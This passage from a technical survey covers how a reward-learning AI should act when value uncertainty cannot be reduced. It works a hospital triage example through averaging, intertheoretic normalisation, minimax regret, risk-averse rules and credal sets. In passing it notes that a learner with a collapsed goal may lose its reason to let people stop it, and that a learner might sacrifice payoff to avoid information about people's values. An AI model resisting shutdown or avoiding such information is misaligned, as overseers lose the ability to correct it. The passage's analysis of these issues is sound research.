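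| Number of weaker questions | Value in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 3 |

If each question deducts 0.05 points, a learner that looks only one question ahead stops, because it calculates that the next question is worth nothing. Yet asking two questions, and a third only if the first two answers match, gains 0.2 points for an average deduction of 0.13. An operator who saw that no single question had any value might wrongly conclude that nobody could find out what the staff want.

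Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information does not have diminishing returns even in simple models, because a learner may need several observations to justify changing its action. The usual guarantee that choosing one question at a time is nearly as good as planning ahead requires diminishing returns, so it does not apply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method plans only one step ahead.

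Economists have studied a related effect since 1984, when Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that this depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that under a natural measure the first small amount always has some value if the decision is a real one. The hospital example shows how both can be right. One weaker question gains 0.029 bits and is worth nothing. Suppose staff answer another question only 2.9% of the time, declining otherwise for reasons unrelated to whether L or W is true, but any answer reveals for certain which is true. That question also gains 0.029 bits, but it is worth 0.029 × 3 = 0.09 points, because its rare answers are strong enough to change the decision.

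A simple remedy is to evaluate questions in blocks. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) notes that one step can be a fixed number of measurements taken without deliberating in between. Blocks of three would solve the problem here. Heckerman and colleagues instead use the statistical properties of large samples to approximate the value of a long series of tests.

Information gain is a safer test of whether uncertainty is reducible, as long as it measures information about the hypotheses themselves. If a question has no information gain, every hypothesis the learner still considers possible predicts the same answers to it. If that is true of all the available questions, and answers are independent once the values are known, then no sequence of those questions can reduce the uncertainty.

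Information about one particular quantity doesn't have this property. Suppose the assistant only wants to know whether the nurses and the surgeons agree, and each group is equally likely to favour L or W, independently of the other. Learning just one group's preference gives the assistant no information about whether they agree, but learning both settles the question.

### Resolved, irrelevant or out of reach

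A learner can avoid the one-step error by calculating what unlimited free answers would be worth. It first groups together hypotheses that predict the same answers to every permitted question. If its model is right, unlimited answers would reveal which group contains the true hypothesis, but the hypotheses within that group would keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior. The learner can then subtract its expected regret at that point from its expected regret now to find how much regret the permitted questions could remove.

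Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.3 for L, 0.2 for H and 0.5 for W, and the permitted questions can separate W from the other two but not L from H. Each hypothesis has its own policy, worth 10 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if not, and the compromise still scores 7. Before asking anything, the assistant picks the compromise, with an expected regret of 3. After unlimited answers, it would score 10 if W were true. Otherwise L would have a probability of 0.6 and H 0.4, and the compromise would still be best at 7. The average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, leaving an expected regret of 1.5, so the permitted questions could remove half of the assistant's expected regret.

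These two figures and the posterior are enough to tell the main cases apart:

| Regret now | Regret after unlimited permitted answers | Posterior | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nearly all on one hypothesis | Resolved |
| Low | Low | Spread over several hypotheses | Does not matter for these decisions |
| High | Low | Spread over several hypotheses | Questions would help, if they are worth their cost |
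| High | High | Spread over several hypotheses | Cannot be resolved with these questions |

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's software distinguishes a run that met its criterion from one that used up its budget or its questions. A reward learner should also report whether more questions of the same kind could have helped. Under the ethics board's ban, the assistant could report that no permitted question separates L from W, that the resulting expected loss is 3 points in each decision where they conflict, and that a single question that separates them would be worth 1 point. The board could then weigh that loss against its reasons for the ban.

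The learner should also report the limits of each conclusion. "Does not matter" applies only to the decisions that the learner considered, and new kinds of patients could change it. "Resolved" may stop being true if values drift, so it needs a date. It may also reflect the prior more than the answers. If the designers gave L a probability of 0.99 at the start, the learner should report that they assumed L, not that it found L to be true. Repeating the calculation with a different prior would show how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

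A missing hypothesis is the hardest error to catch, because the learner may report "resolved" when it has only picked the best of several wrong hypotheses. Operators can look for signs of this by checking whether new answers match the learner's predictions, repeating questions, and allowing "neither" as an answer. But none of these checks would detect a missing hypothesis that predicts the same answers as L to every permitted question.

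## How should a learner act on uncertainty that will not shrink?

Under the ethics board's ban, the hospital assistant can't ask anything that would distinguish L (save the most life-years) from W (treat the worst-off first), but it must still rank patients. It can choose policy l, which suits L, policy w, which suits W, or the compromise c. Researchers have proposed several rules for such choices, but they often lead to different choices, and most need something the data can't supply.

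### Averaging over what remains

If the assistant maximises its expected payoff, it picks c at even odds (7 against 5 for the others) and l when L has a probability of 0.8 (8 against 7 for c).

An agent that was certain of a single reward function, one that gave l a value of 8, c a value of 7 and w a value of 2, would make the same choice. This is true in general because a policy's value V is a weighted sum of rewards. Averaging the values over the hypotheses therefore gives the same result as averaging the rewards first:

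Σ P(h) V(policy, r_h) = V(policy, Σ P(h) r_h)

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this fact in a short proof of Ramachandran and Amir's result about the average reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues saw averaging as a drawback because it makes the robot ignore the uncertainty they had worked to give it. Once such a learner has nothing left to learn, it acts as if it had one fixed goal, which also affects whether it has any reason to let people stop it.

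Another complaint is that the mean reward function can lead to behaviour that doesn't match what people did. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats this complaint from earlier work. The assistant's choice of c at even odds is similar, since c is not the best policy under either hypothesis. That would be a fault if the designers wanted the assistant to imitate someone, but c is a sensible choice if they want it to do well, because guessing between l and w scores only 5 on average.

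A more serious problem is that the result can depend on how the designers listed the hypotheses, because under the ban the posterior equals the prior. Suppose they split W into three versions that define "worst-off" slightly differently but all favour policy w. If they give each of the four hypotheses the same probability, the three versions of W have a combined probability of 0.75. Policy w is then worth 7.5, so the assistant picks it over c, and no permitted answer will ever correct this.

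### The missing exchange rate

Averaging also assumes that a point under L is worth as much as a point under W. Suppose we tripled W's payoffs, so that l, w and c scored 0, 30 and 21 under W. W would still rank every policy and gamble the same way. But when L has a probability of 0.8, c is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 21 = 9.8 and l is still worth 8, so the assistant switches to c.

The multiplier alone can produce any of the three choices. With the probability of L fixed at 0.8, the assistant picks l if the multiplier is below 1.7, c if it is between 1.7 and 9.3, and w if it is higher. (Adding a constant to all of W's payoffs makes no difference, because it raises every policy's average equally.)

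People's choices reveal the multiplier only if the designers assume a value for β, the measure of how reliable people are, because dividing β by three would exactly cancel the tripling. A designer who assumes the same β under L and W therefore sets the exchange rate by assumption. If L and W are hypotheses about what is right, even that assumption may not help, because the consistency of the staff's answers need not reflect how much is morally at stake.

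Philosophers call this the problem of *intertheoretic comparisons*. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose solving it by rescaling the theories so that the values each assigns have the same variance. In the hospital, the payoffs under L have a standard deviation of 4.2, and the tripled payoffs under W have a standard deviation of 12.6. Dividing each set by its own standard deviation undoes the tripling, and the assistant goes back to l.

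They aim to give theories "equal say", so that two theories with the same probability have the same influence on decisions. They prove that, under the ordinary geometric measure of distance, a theory's standard deviation is proportional to its distance from a theory that is indifferent between all options. Other measures of distance lead to other methods, such as giving every theory the same gap between its best and worst options.

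They reject range normalisation because of cases like this one. Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation treats the lie as being as bad under the absolutist theory as the ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, which implies that she should tell the truth. Variance normalisation gives the absolutist theory less weight.

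One objection to variance normalisation is that it can erase real differences in how much people care. If the staff who favour W really care three times as much, the tripled payoffs were correct. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly.

The method's result also depends on which options the designers include. Suppose they add a policy d that scores −20 under L and 0 under W. Policy w is better than d under both hypotheses, so the assistant has no reason to choose d. But adding d raises the standard deviation of L's payoffs to 11.7 and leaves W's at 4.4, which reduces L's influence. With L at 0.8 and the original payoffs for the other policies, the assistant now picks c instead of l.

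*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) reports the same effect in simulated agents that divided their confidence between utilitarianism and deontology. The agents could divert a runaway trolley away from several people and towards one. They did so less often when given a "doomsday" button that is wrong to press under either theory, because avoiding doomsday used up more of utilitarianism's influence than of deontology's.

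Ecoffet and Lehman also tried giving each theory a budget of votes to allocate freely. This method was immune to the doomsday button, but it almost never chose a compromise, because the theory with more support could always determine the outcome. An assistant built this way would probably never pick c. They trace the trade-off to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no deterministic voting system can have every desirable property.

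If the learner normalised over every decision it might face, instead of one at a time, any single option would have less influence. MacAskill and colleagues prefer this because normalising decision by decision can produce cycles, in which the learner picks A over B, B over C and C over A. But normalising over every decision requires a probability distribution over all possible options, which is another prior that no data will correct. One of their collaborators wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that in a sense the project had failed, because it found no clearly best method.

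Designers could instead ask people for the exchange rate. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking experts what an agent should do when it is unsure which theory is right. If a doctor thinks the assistant should switch from c to l once L is more than 70% likely, that matches the original payoffs. A doctor who would wait until 87.5% is treating W's payoffs as three times as large. These answers are new evidence, but doctors may disagree, and some may have no view.

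### Rules that use no probabilities

Designers who don't trust their prior can use *minimax regret*, a rule that doesn't need one. It picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Policy | Regret if L is true | Regret if W is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| w | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant picks c, which scores at most 3 points below the best policy if either L or W is true. A simpler rule, *maximin*, picks the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. This is also c, which never scores below 7. But suppose the designers add 10 to every payoff under W. Nobody's choices would reveal the change, yet the worst-case payoff for l rises to 10, so maximin now picks l. Minimax regret still picks c because the regrets stay the same.

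Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem when they planned for the worst case. They had to choose a reference point for each reward function, and the choice substantially affected how well their robot performed.

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in the 1950s, without endorsing it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) used it for planning when people can't state their rewards precisely. The software asks whether a reward is above some number, and concentrates on rewards that affect either its current plan or the plan that could outperform it by the most. In tests with 50 unknown rewards, it eliminated all regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty didn't matter for choosing a plan.

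One weakness of minimax regret is that it still needs an exchange rate, because it compares regrets under different hypotheses. If W's payoffs were four times as large, choosing c could lose 12 points and choosing w only 10, so the assistant would pick w.

The minimax-regret choice can also depend on options the assistant doesn't choose. Suppose we add a policy e, which scores −10 under L and 20 under W. The largest regrets become 20 for l, 10 for w, 13 for c and 20 for e, so the assistant switches from c to w. For a related reason, *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), a paper on choosing sequences of medical treatments, uses maximin instead. Maximin makes more sense for a measured health outcome, which has the same zero point throughout, than for rival value hypotheses, which may not share one.

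Without a compromise policy, minimax regret would have the assistant choose between l and w by tossing a coin, even if L had a probability of 0.99. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a similar result for policymakers who apply an experiment to a different population. If the populations might differ enough, minimax regret ignores the experiment and treats both options equally.

Low regret is no evidence that the learner has found out what people value. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a bound on regret for one set of options generally doesn't hold for another.

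### Measuring how uninformative the feedback is

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend worst-case reasoning to any task that uses a learned reward function. They start from the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback. The designers then specify the task by giving the loss that each possible output x would cause under each reward function r. The learner picks the output whose worst loss is smallest, and reports that loss:

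uninformativeness = min over x of [max over feasible r of loss(r, x)]

When the task is choosing a policy and the loss is regret, this is minimax regret. Under the ban, the feasible set contains both L and W, and the assistant's feedback has an uninformativeness of 3. If the sickest patient would also gain the most years, the uninformativeness is 0. Uninformativeness therefore depends on both the feedback and the task.

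In a simulated example of the method, a person named Alice likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The learner must estimate how much she prefers driving down the right side of a road to driving down the left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including one demonstration and several comparisons, the answer could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner reports the midpoint, 0.2, which is guaranteed to be off by at most 0.82.

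Most existing methods would pick some reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the truth, which in this example could be off by up to 1.64. The robust estimate halves the worst-case error, but its guarantee is too weak to establish even which side Alice prefers. The advantage is that the designers know this before they rely on the estimate.

The guarantee also depends on all rewards lying between 0 and 1. If someone prefers one route to another, their rewards multiplied by a million would fit that preference just as well, so without a limit on size, the worst-case loss in a task like this could be infinite. The limit therefore serves much the same purpose as an exchange rate.

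### Accepting some risk

Between averaging and worst-case rules are rules that keep the probabilities but give extra weight to bad outcomes. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced one called BROIL, which maximises

λ × (average payoff) + (1 − λ) × (average payoff in the worst cases)

The second average, the *conditional value at risk*, is taken over the worst cases that make up a fixed share of the learner's probability, such as 5%. At λ = 1 the rule is ordinary averaging. When L has a probability of 0.8, policy l scores 0 in the worst 5% of cases, so its total is 8λ. Policy c always scores at least 7, so the assistant picks l only if λ is above 0.875.

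Brown and colleagues tested the rule on a factory that must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving a part in place usually costs little, but has a small chance of costing a lot. The averaging policy never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Policies between these two could give up a little average return for much better results in the worst cases. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous movements and to environments whose workings the learner doesn't know.

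More recent work applies the same idea to language models, which can exploit errors in a learned reward function. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalises responses whose reward is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging, planning for the worst case and subtracting a penalty for variance are all special cases or approximations of one formula:

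adjusted payoff = −η log Σ P(h) exp(−payoff under h / η)

A large η gives the average, and an η close to zero gives the worst case. With L at 0.8, policy l has an adjusted payoff of 7.6 when η is 20 and 5.9 when η is 5. The assistant switches to c, which is always worth 7, when η falls below about 9.6. The variance penalty is a good approximation when η is large, but when η is 0.5 it gives l a value of −8, which is lower than l can score under either hypothesis.

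*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that is "risk-averse" in a different sense, because it improves a model's worst responses as judged by one reward function. The method offers no protection if that reward function is wrong.

### Comparing the rules

The table shows what the assistant would choose under each rule. BROIL uses λ = 0.5 and the worst 5% of cases.

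| Rule | L at 0.8 | L at 0.99 | L at 0.8, W's payoffs tripled | L at 0.8, 10 added to W's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | l | l | c | l |
| Averaging after variance normalisation | l | l | l | l |
| Maximin | c | c | c | l |
| Minimax regret | c | c | c | c |
| BROIL | c | l | c | l |

In the second column, where L has a probability of 0.99, l is worth 9.9 on average, so the two worst-case rules give up an average of 2.9 points per decision to guard against a 1% chance that L is false. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway. *Inverse Reward Design* describes a robot that learned its task on maps without lava and, because it planned for the worst, avoided lava the first time it encountered any. The paper notes that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason.

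Far-fetched hypotheses make this worse. Suppose the designers add a one-in-a-million hypothesis under which c scores −1,000 and the other policies score 0. Both worst-case rules then stop selecting c. Its average score falls by only 0.001, and BROIL's result hardly changes either. But if c scored −10 million under the new hypothesis, averaging and BROIL would stop selecting it too. Of the rules in the table, only variance normalisation would still be unaffected by the hypothesis.

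Worst-case rules handle the earlier problem of splitting W into three versions better than averaging does. Listing W more times doesn't change any policy's largest regret, whereas it moved averaging from c to w. A badly chosen list can still mislead either approach, because averaging depends on how much probability each entry gets and worst-case rules depend on which entries are included. Some researchers therefore use a set of probability distributions (a credal set) instead of a single distribution or none.

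Variance normalisation looks best in the table, but only because the table keeps the same three policies throughout. All of these rules still require a judgment about what is at stake under each hypothesis. For the hospital, the most defensible approach is probably to ask people for the exchange rate, then check whether the choice stays the same across a reasonable range of answers. With L at 0.8, any multiplier between 2 and 9 leads to c, so the staff would not need to agree on an exact figure.

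### Keeping options open

A learner that can't decide well now might try to avoid committing to a policy. Suppose the hospital is buying the assistant's software for two years. A fixed contract locks in one policy, and a flexible one allows a change after the first year for an extra fee. At even odds, the best starting policy is c, which scores 7 a year.

If the board lifts the ban after a year and the staff's answers reveal whether L or W is true, the assistant can score 10 in the second year instead of 7. Flexibility is then worth 3 points, or 1 point if the board allows only one discriminating question. If the ban stays and nothing else changes, flexibility is worth nothing because the assistant would pick c again. With a 20% chance that the board lifts the ban completely, the hospital should give up at most 0.6 points for flexibility.

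The value of an open option therefore depends on what the learner expects to find out. An averaging learner can account for this value if it plans with its full posterior and considers how later answers could change it. It can't if its designers have replaced the posterior with the mean reward function, because its values for l, w and c would then stay at 5, 5 and 7 whatever the staff said later. It would have no reason to give anything up to keep its options open.

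Treating uncertainty as permanently irreducible is risky, because new observations may become possible when a board changes its rules or people have had time to reflect. If values keep changing, staying flexible also remains useful, provided the learner can observe the changes. If there is a moral fact that nobody could ever discover, waiting won't help the learner find it.

Waiting also has downsides, which vary with the hypothesis. If the assistant withheld treatment until the board decided, some patients might die, and the loss could be greatest under W. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected their robot's uncertainty to be most useful for asking its designer follow-up questions. A robot that stops in front of something that could be lava or gold benefits from stopping only if someone is likely to answer its question.

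## Should unresolvable uncertainty be represented by a set of probabilities?

While the ethics board's ban lasts, no permitted answer can correct the hospital assistant's prior for L (save the most life-years), which its designers guessed. If the assistant averages payoffs, its choice between the compromise policy, c, and policy l, which suits L, depends on that guess.

The designers could instead give the assistant a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that together represent its beliefs. Suppose they consult several careful colleagues, whose probabilities for L run from 0.4 to 0.9. The assistant can keep every probability in that range, so its operators can see which of its choices depend on a guess.

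### Why one probability may be too precise

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley have argued that when evidence is weak, uncertainty should be represented by a set of probabilities. Levi thought that an exact probability can be "unwarranted and arbitrary", even for someone with unlimited time and computing power. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against them but gives a good example of what they had in mind. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to defend any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

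The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody knows anything about the other. A single probability of heads would probably be 0.5 for both, but a set of probabilities, called a credal set, can contain only 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

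Defenders of single probabilities reply that another toss would reveal the difference, because it would hardly change the first probability but would change the second a lot. This reply works for coins, but under the ban a wild guess about L looks just as stable as a well-founded estimate.

People's choices sometimes fit a set of probabilities better than a single one. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse. Someone who thinks the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and judges each bet by its worst case would make both choices. Some experiments have found that this pattern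 is less common than researchers usually assume.

### Lower and upper expectations

Each probability in the set gives a policy its own expected payoff. The lowest and highest of these are the policy's *lower expectation* and *upper expectation*:

lower(policy) = min over p in the set of Σ p(h) V(policy, h)

upper(policy) = max over p in the set of Σ p(h) V(policy, h)

The sum runs over the value hypotheses h, and V is the payoff. With p for the probability of L, the assistant's original payoff table gives:

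| Policy | Expected payoff | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | 10p | 4 | 9 |
| w (suits W, treat the worst-off first) | 10(1 − p) | 1 | 6 |
| c | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The assistant learns from an answer by applying Bayes' rule to each probability in the set separately. If the board allowed one discriminating question and the answer was A, the odds of L would quadruple for every probability in the set, and the range would move from 0.4–0.9 to 0.73–0.97. Policy l would then be best under every probability in the set. Answers to agreeing and toss-up questions don't change any of the probabilities.

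Three rules for choosing with a credal set are common:

- The *worst-case rule* picks the policy with the highest lower expectation, which is c.
- *Maximality* rules out a policy if some other policy is better under every member. Policy c always beats w, so w is out. Policy l beats c only when p is above 0.7, so both l and c remain.
- *E-admissibility* keeps every policy that is best under at least one member. Policy c is best from 0.4 to 0.7 and l is best above that. Policy w would need a probability below 0.3, so it is out here too.

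E-admissibility and maximality can disagree. If the compromise scored only 4.5, then at each probability at least one of l and w would beat it, so E-admissibility would rule it out. Maximality would allow it, because neither l nor w alone would beat it at every probability. If the assistant could also toss a coin between l and w, which is worth 5 whatever p is, maximality would rule out the compromise too. Bradley and Steele (2016) note in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the two rules usually agree.

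A credal set still requires an exchange rate between hypotheses. If W's payoffs were three times as large, w would be best at the low end of the range, c in the middle and l at the high end, so none of the three policies would be ruled out.

### When several options survive

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, show that a set of probabilities (a credal set) generally gives only a partial ranking, which can leave two options incomparable. They argue that a forecaster who holds such a set can't complete the ranking alone without abandoning the uncertainty, so whoever uses the forecast must supply a rule, such as averaging over the set or taking the worst case.

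For the hospital, this suggests that the assistant should report that w is ruled out, that l and c remain, and that the choice between them depends on whether L is more than 70% likely. The people responsible can then choose, or choose a tie-breaking rule in advance. If the assistant has to act before they do, c is a reasonable default because, over the whole range of probabilities, it falls short of the best policy by at most 2 points on average, while l can fall short by 3. The assistant should also stick to one of the two, because switching at random would treat similar patients differently for no reason.

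Forecasters can be paid so that they do best by reporting their true probability, but earlier impossibility results show that such payments don't extend straightforwardly to ranges of probabilities. Singh and colleagues get around this by having the decision-maker announce how likely it is to use each of various rules, but not which one it will use.

### A set that never learns

An assistant can't learn about L if its set starts with every probability between 0 and 1. Yet this seems to be the right starting set if the assistant should include every probability that the evidence allows and there is no evidence yet. Ten typical discriminating answers multiply the odds of L by 4,096, but a member of the set that started at odds of 1 to 4,096 only reaches even odds, and others started lower still. Every final probability can be reached from some starting probability, so the range after the answers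 is the same as before.

Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes the same problem for a coin of unknown bias. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the probability of heads on the next toss should be close to 0.5, but the set still contains every value from 0 to 1. Joyce accepts this result, arguing that people who know nothing about the coin also know nothing about how the tosses should change their opinion. Walley accepts that a completely uninformative set is useless in practice, but points out that evidence can still narrow a nearly uninformative one.

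For the assistant, it is enough to exclude probabilities very close to 0 and 1. If the set runs from 0.001 to 0.999, ten typical answers raise its lower end to 0.80, and l becomes the best policy under every probability in the set.

The coin is harder, because each member of the set is a distribution over possible biases, and some members barely change in response to evidence. Vallinder proves that it isn't enough to require every member to start with a moderate probability of heads and not to rule out any range of biases. A member whose prior is equivalent to a million imaginary tosses, 80% of them heads, still gives heads a probability of 0.7997 after the thousand real ones. Limiting the number of imaginary tosses solves this. If every prior is a beta distribution equivalent to only two, the probability of heads after the same thousand real tosses ranges from 0.499 to 0.501 across the set.

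Vallinder's deeper objection is that any such limit goes beyond the evidence, which was also the original complaint against single probabilities. This is a serious problem for Joyce's view that the evidence alone should determine the set. It is less serious for designers who use a set to find out how much their guesses matter, because they can admit that they chose its limits. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that the failure to learn doesn't affect a large class of sets.

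### Evidence that widens the set

New evidence can also widen a range, an effect called *dilation*. Suppose someone sends the assistant a note saying that the staff want L. Whatever the staff want, the sender is equally likely to tell the truth or to claim the opposite. Before the note arrives, every member of the set assigns a probability of 0.5 to the sender being truthful. Afterwards, each member's probability that the sender is truthful equals its probability for L, so the range widens from a single point to 0.4–0.9. If the note had named W, the range would have widened to 0.1–0.6.

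The philosopher Roger White used a similar example in 2010 to argue against sets of probabilities. If the assistant knows in advance that either note will leave it with a wide range, starting with an exact 0.5 is odd.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that colleagues with different exact probabilities for L would also come to disagree about the sender, and none of them would be unreasonable. Each would still expect their probability about the sender to stay the same on average. For example, the colleague who gives L a probability of 0.9 considers the two notes equally likely, and would move from 0.5 to 0.9 after one note and to 0.1 after the other.

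This seems a good reply, but it means the width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence is behind it. A reward learner could also run into dilation routinely. Suppose some members of the assistant's set give probability 1 to staff choosing what they prefer, and others give probability 1 to staff choosing the opposite. One discriminating answer then widens the range for L from 0.4–0.9 to 0.14–0.97, and further answers in the same direction widen it more. If every member instead gives a 99% probability to staff choosing what they prefer, the same answer narrows the range.

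### Sure gains left behind

Elga's main argument against credal sets uses two bets on whether it will rain, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

Someone with a single probability of rain would reject bet A only if that probability was above 0.6 and bet B only if it was below 0.4, so they would never reject both. But suppose their probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility permit rejecting each bet when it is offered, so they permit giving up the sure $5 from accepting both.

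Elga considers several ways out:

- People could value bets at the midpoint of the range. But if the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, it is strange for it to support an exact price.
- Rejecting A could narrow the range, so that B becomes attractive. But turning down a bet is no evidence of rain.
- People could plan ahead, and accept B because they rejected A. But once A is gone, B has the same consequences as if A had never been on offer, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

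Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument fails against the worst-case rule. A person who follows this rule foresees that they would also take B if they took A, for a sure $5, and would reject B if they rejected A, so they take both. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013) offers another rule that solves Elga's puzzle in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve.

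Planning ahead is a better answer for a machine than Elga thinks it is for a person. Designers care about the total result, and they can program the machine to compare whole plans and carry out the one it chose. Rejecting both bets is worth $0 and accepting both is worth $5 under every probability function in the set, so even maximality rules out rejecting both. Planning ahead works only for choices that the designers or the machine can foresee.

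### Paying to avoid free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected payoff of a learner with a single prior, because at worst the learner can ignore it. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that this guarantee can fail for a learner with a credal set.

In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 points or loses 1. The probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of 1 point.

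Suppose the player can find out which urn the coin selected before deciding whether to bet. Since that urn might contain any number of black marbles, the probability of black dilates to the range from 0 to 1, and the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. Under the worst-case rule, the player then rejects the bet and ends up with 0. A player who foresees this would give up nearly a point to avoid finding out which urn was selected.

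A reward learner that made sacrifices to avoid information about people would be alarming. The assistant's original decision doesn't have this problem, because c is worth 7 whatever the probabilities are. After any answer, the worst-case rule gives up c only for a policy whose expected value is above 7 under every probability in the set, so free questions can't make the assistant worse off than choosing c now. With the range from 0.4 to 0.9, one free discriminating question raises its lower expectation from 7 to 7.12. The problem arises when a learner's current choice looks safe only because unknown quantities cancel out, as they do across the two urns.

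Bradley and Steele prefer maximality for this reason. They prove that it sometimes permits paying to avoid free information but never requires it, and they add that earlier work shows no rule for imprecise probabilities can do better. Committing to a plan also helps, because the plan "find out which urn it is, then bet anyway" is worth 1 point under every member of the set, the same as betting without finding out.

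### Imprecise beliefs and incomplete preferences

So far, the range from 0.4 to 0.9 has represented beliefs about which of L and W is true. If life-years and severity both matter, the same range could instead represent the acceptable weights on life-years, with the remaining weight on severity. The staff's preferences would then be *incomplete*, and there would be no sharp ranking for the assistant to have beliefs about. One policy would be better than another only if it were better at every acceptable weight.

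The payoff table is the same whether the range represents beliefs or acceptable weights. Policy l is worth between 4 and 9, w between 1 and 6, and c is worth 7, so w is ruled out and l and c remain. But the assistant should respond to answers differently in the two cases. If the range represents beliefs, a discriminating answer is evidence about which hypothesis is true, whereas if it represents acceptable weights, an answer shows only that someone who had to choose picked patient A. An assistant that applied Bayes' rule to the weights would treat ten typical answers as almost proving that severity doesn't matter.

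Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* argues that a probability may be imprecise because information is missing, and a utility because experience is missing. Reflection cannot make up for either. For example, someone who has never lived with a serious disability might have no exact view of how bad it would be, however many statistics they read.

A learner may not know whether people are unsure which of two options is better or have incomplete preferences between them. Slightly improving one option often fails to settle the choice in either case, so it can't distinguish the two, but new information sometimes can. If people understand everything relevant and still regard both options as acceptable, incomplete preferences become more plausible.

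### Credal sets in machine learning

Credal sets are becoming more common in machine learning. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, list uses including classification, neural networks, causal inference and active learning. Researchers often build the set from the predictions of several trained models. Chau and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the gap between lower and upper probabilities, and tested their measure on classifiers that can withhold a prediction when uncertainty is high. It did well against established measures, and outperformed them when there were too many categories for the older methods to handle.

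However, the set is only as good as the models in it. A credal set built from Young's eight networks would have been nearly a single point, because the networks had all converged on the same hedged prediction.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, put credal sets inside the hypotheses themselves. In an ordinary *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a random outcome. In a *robust* bandit, each hypothesis gives every action a credal set of outcome distributions, and an adversary may pick a different distribution from the set in each round. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its target is the best payoff that someone who did know could guarantee:

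V* = max over actions x of [min over P in h*(x) of the expected reward]

Here h* is the true hypothesis, and regret is the total shortfall from V* over T rounds. For a class of problems in which the rewards and the constraints on average outcomes are linear, Kosoy and Pathak prove that an efficient algorithm can keep regret to roughly √T. Playing a hundred times as many rounds then increases regret only about tenfold, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can solve them.

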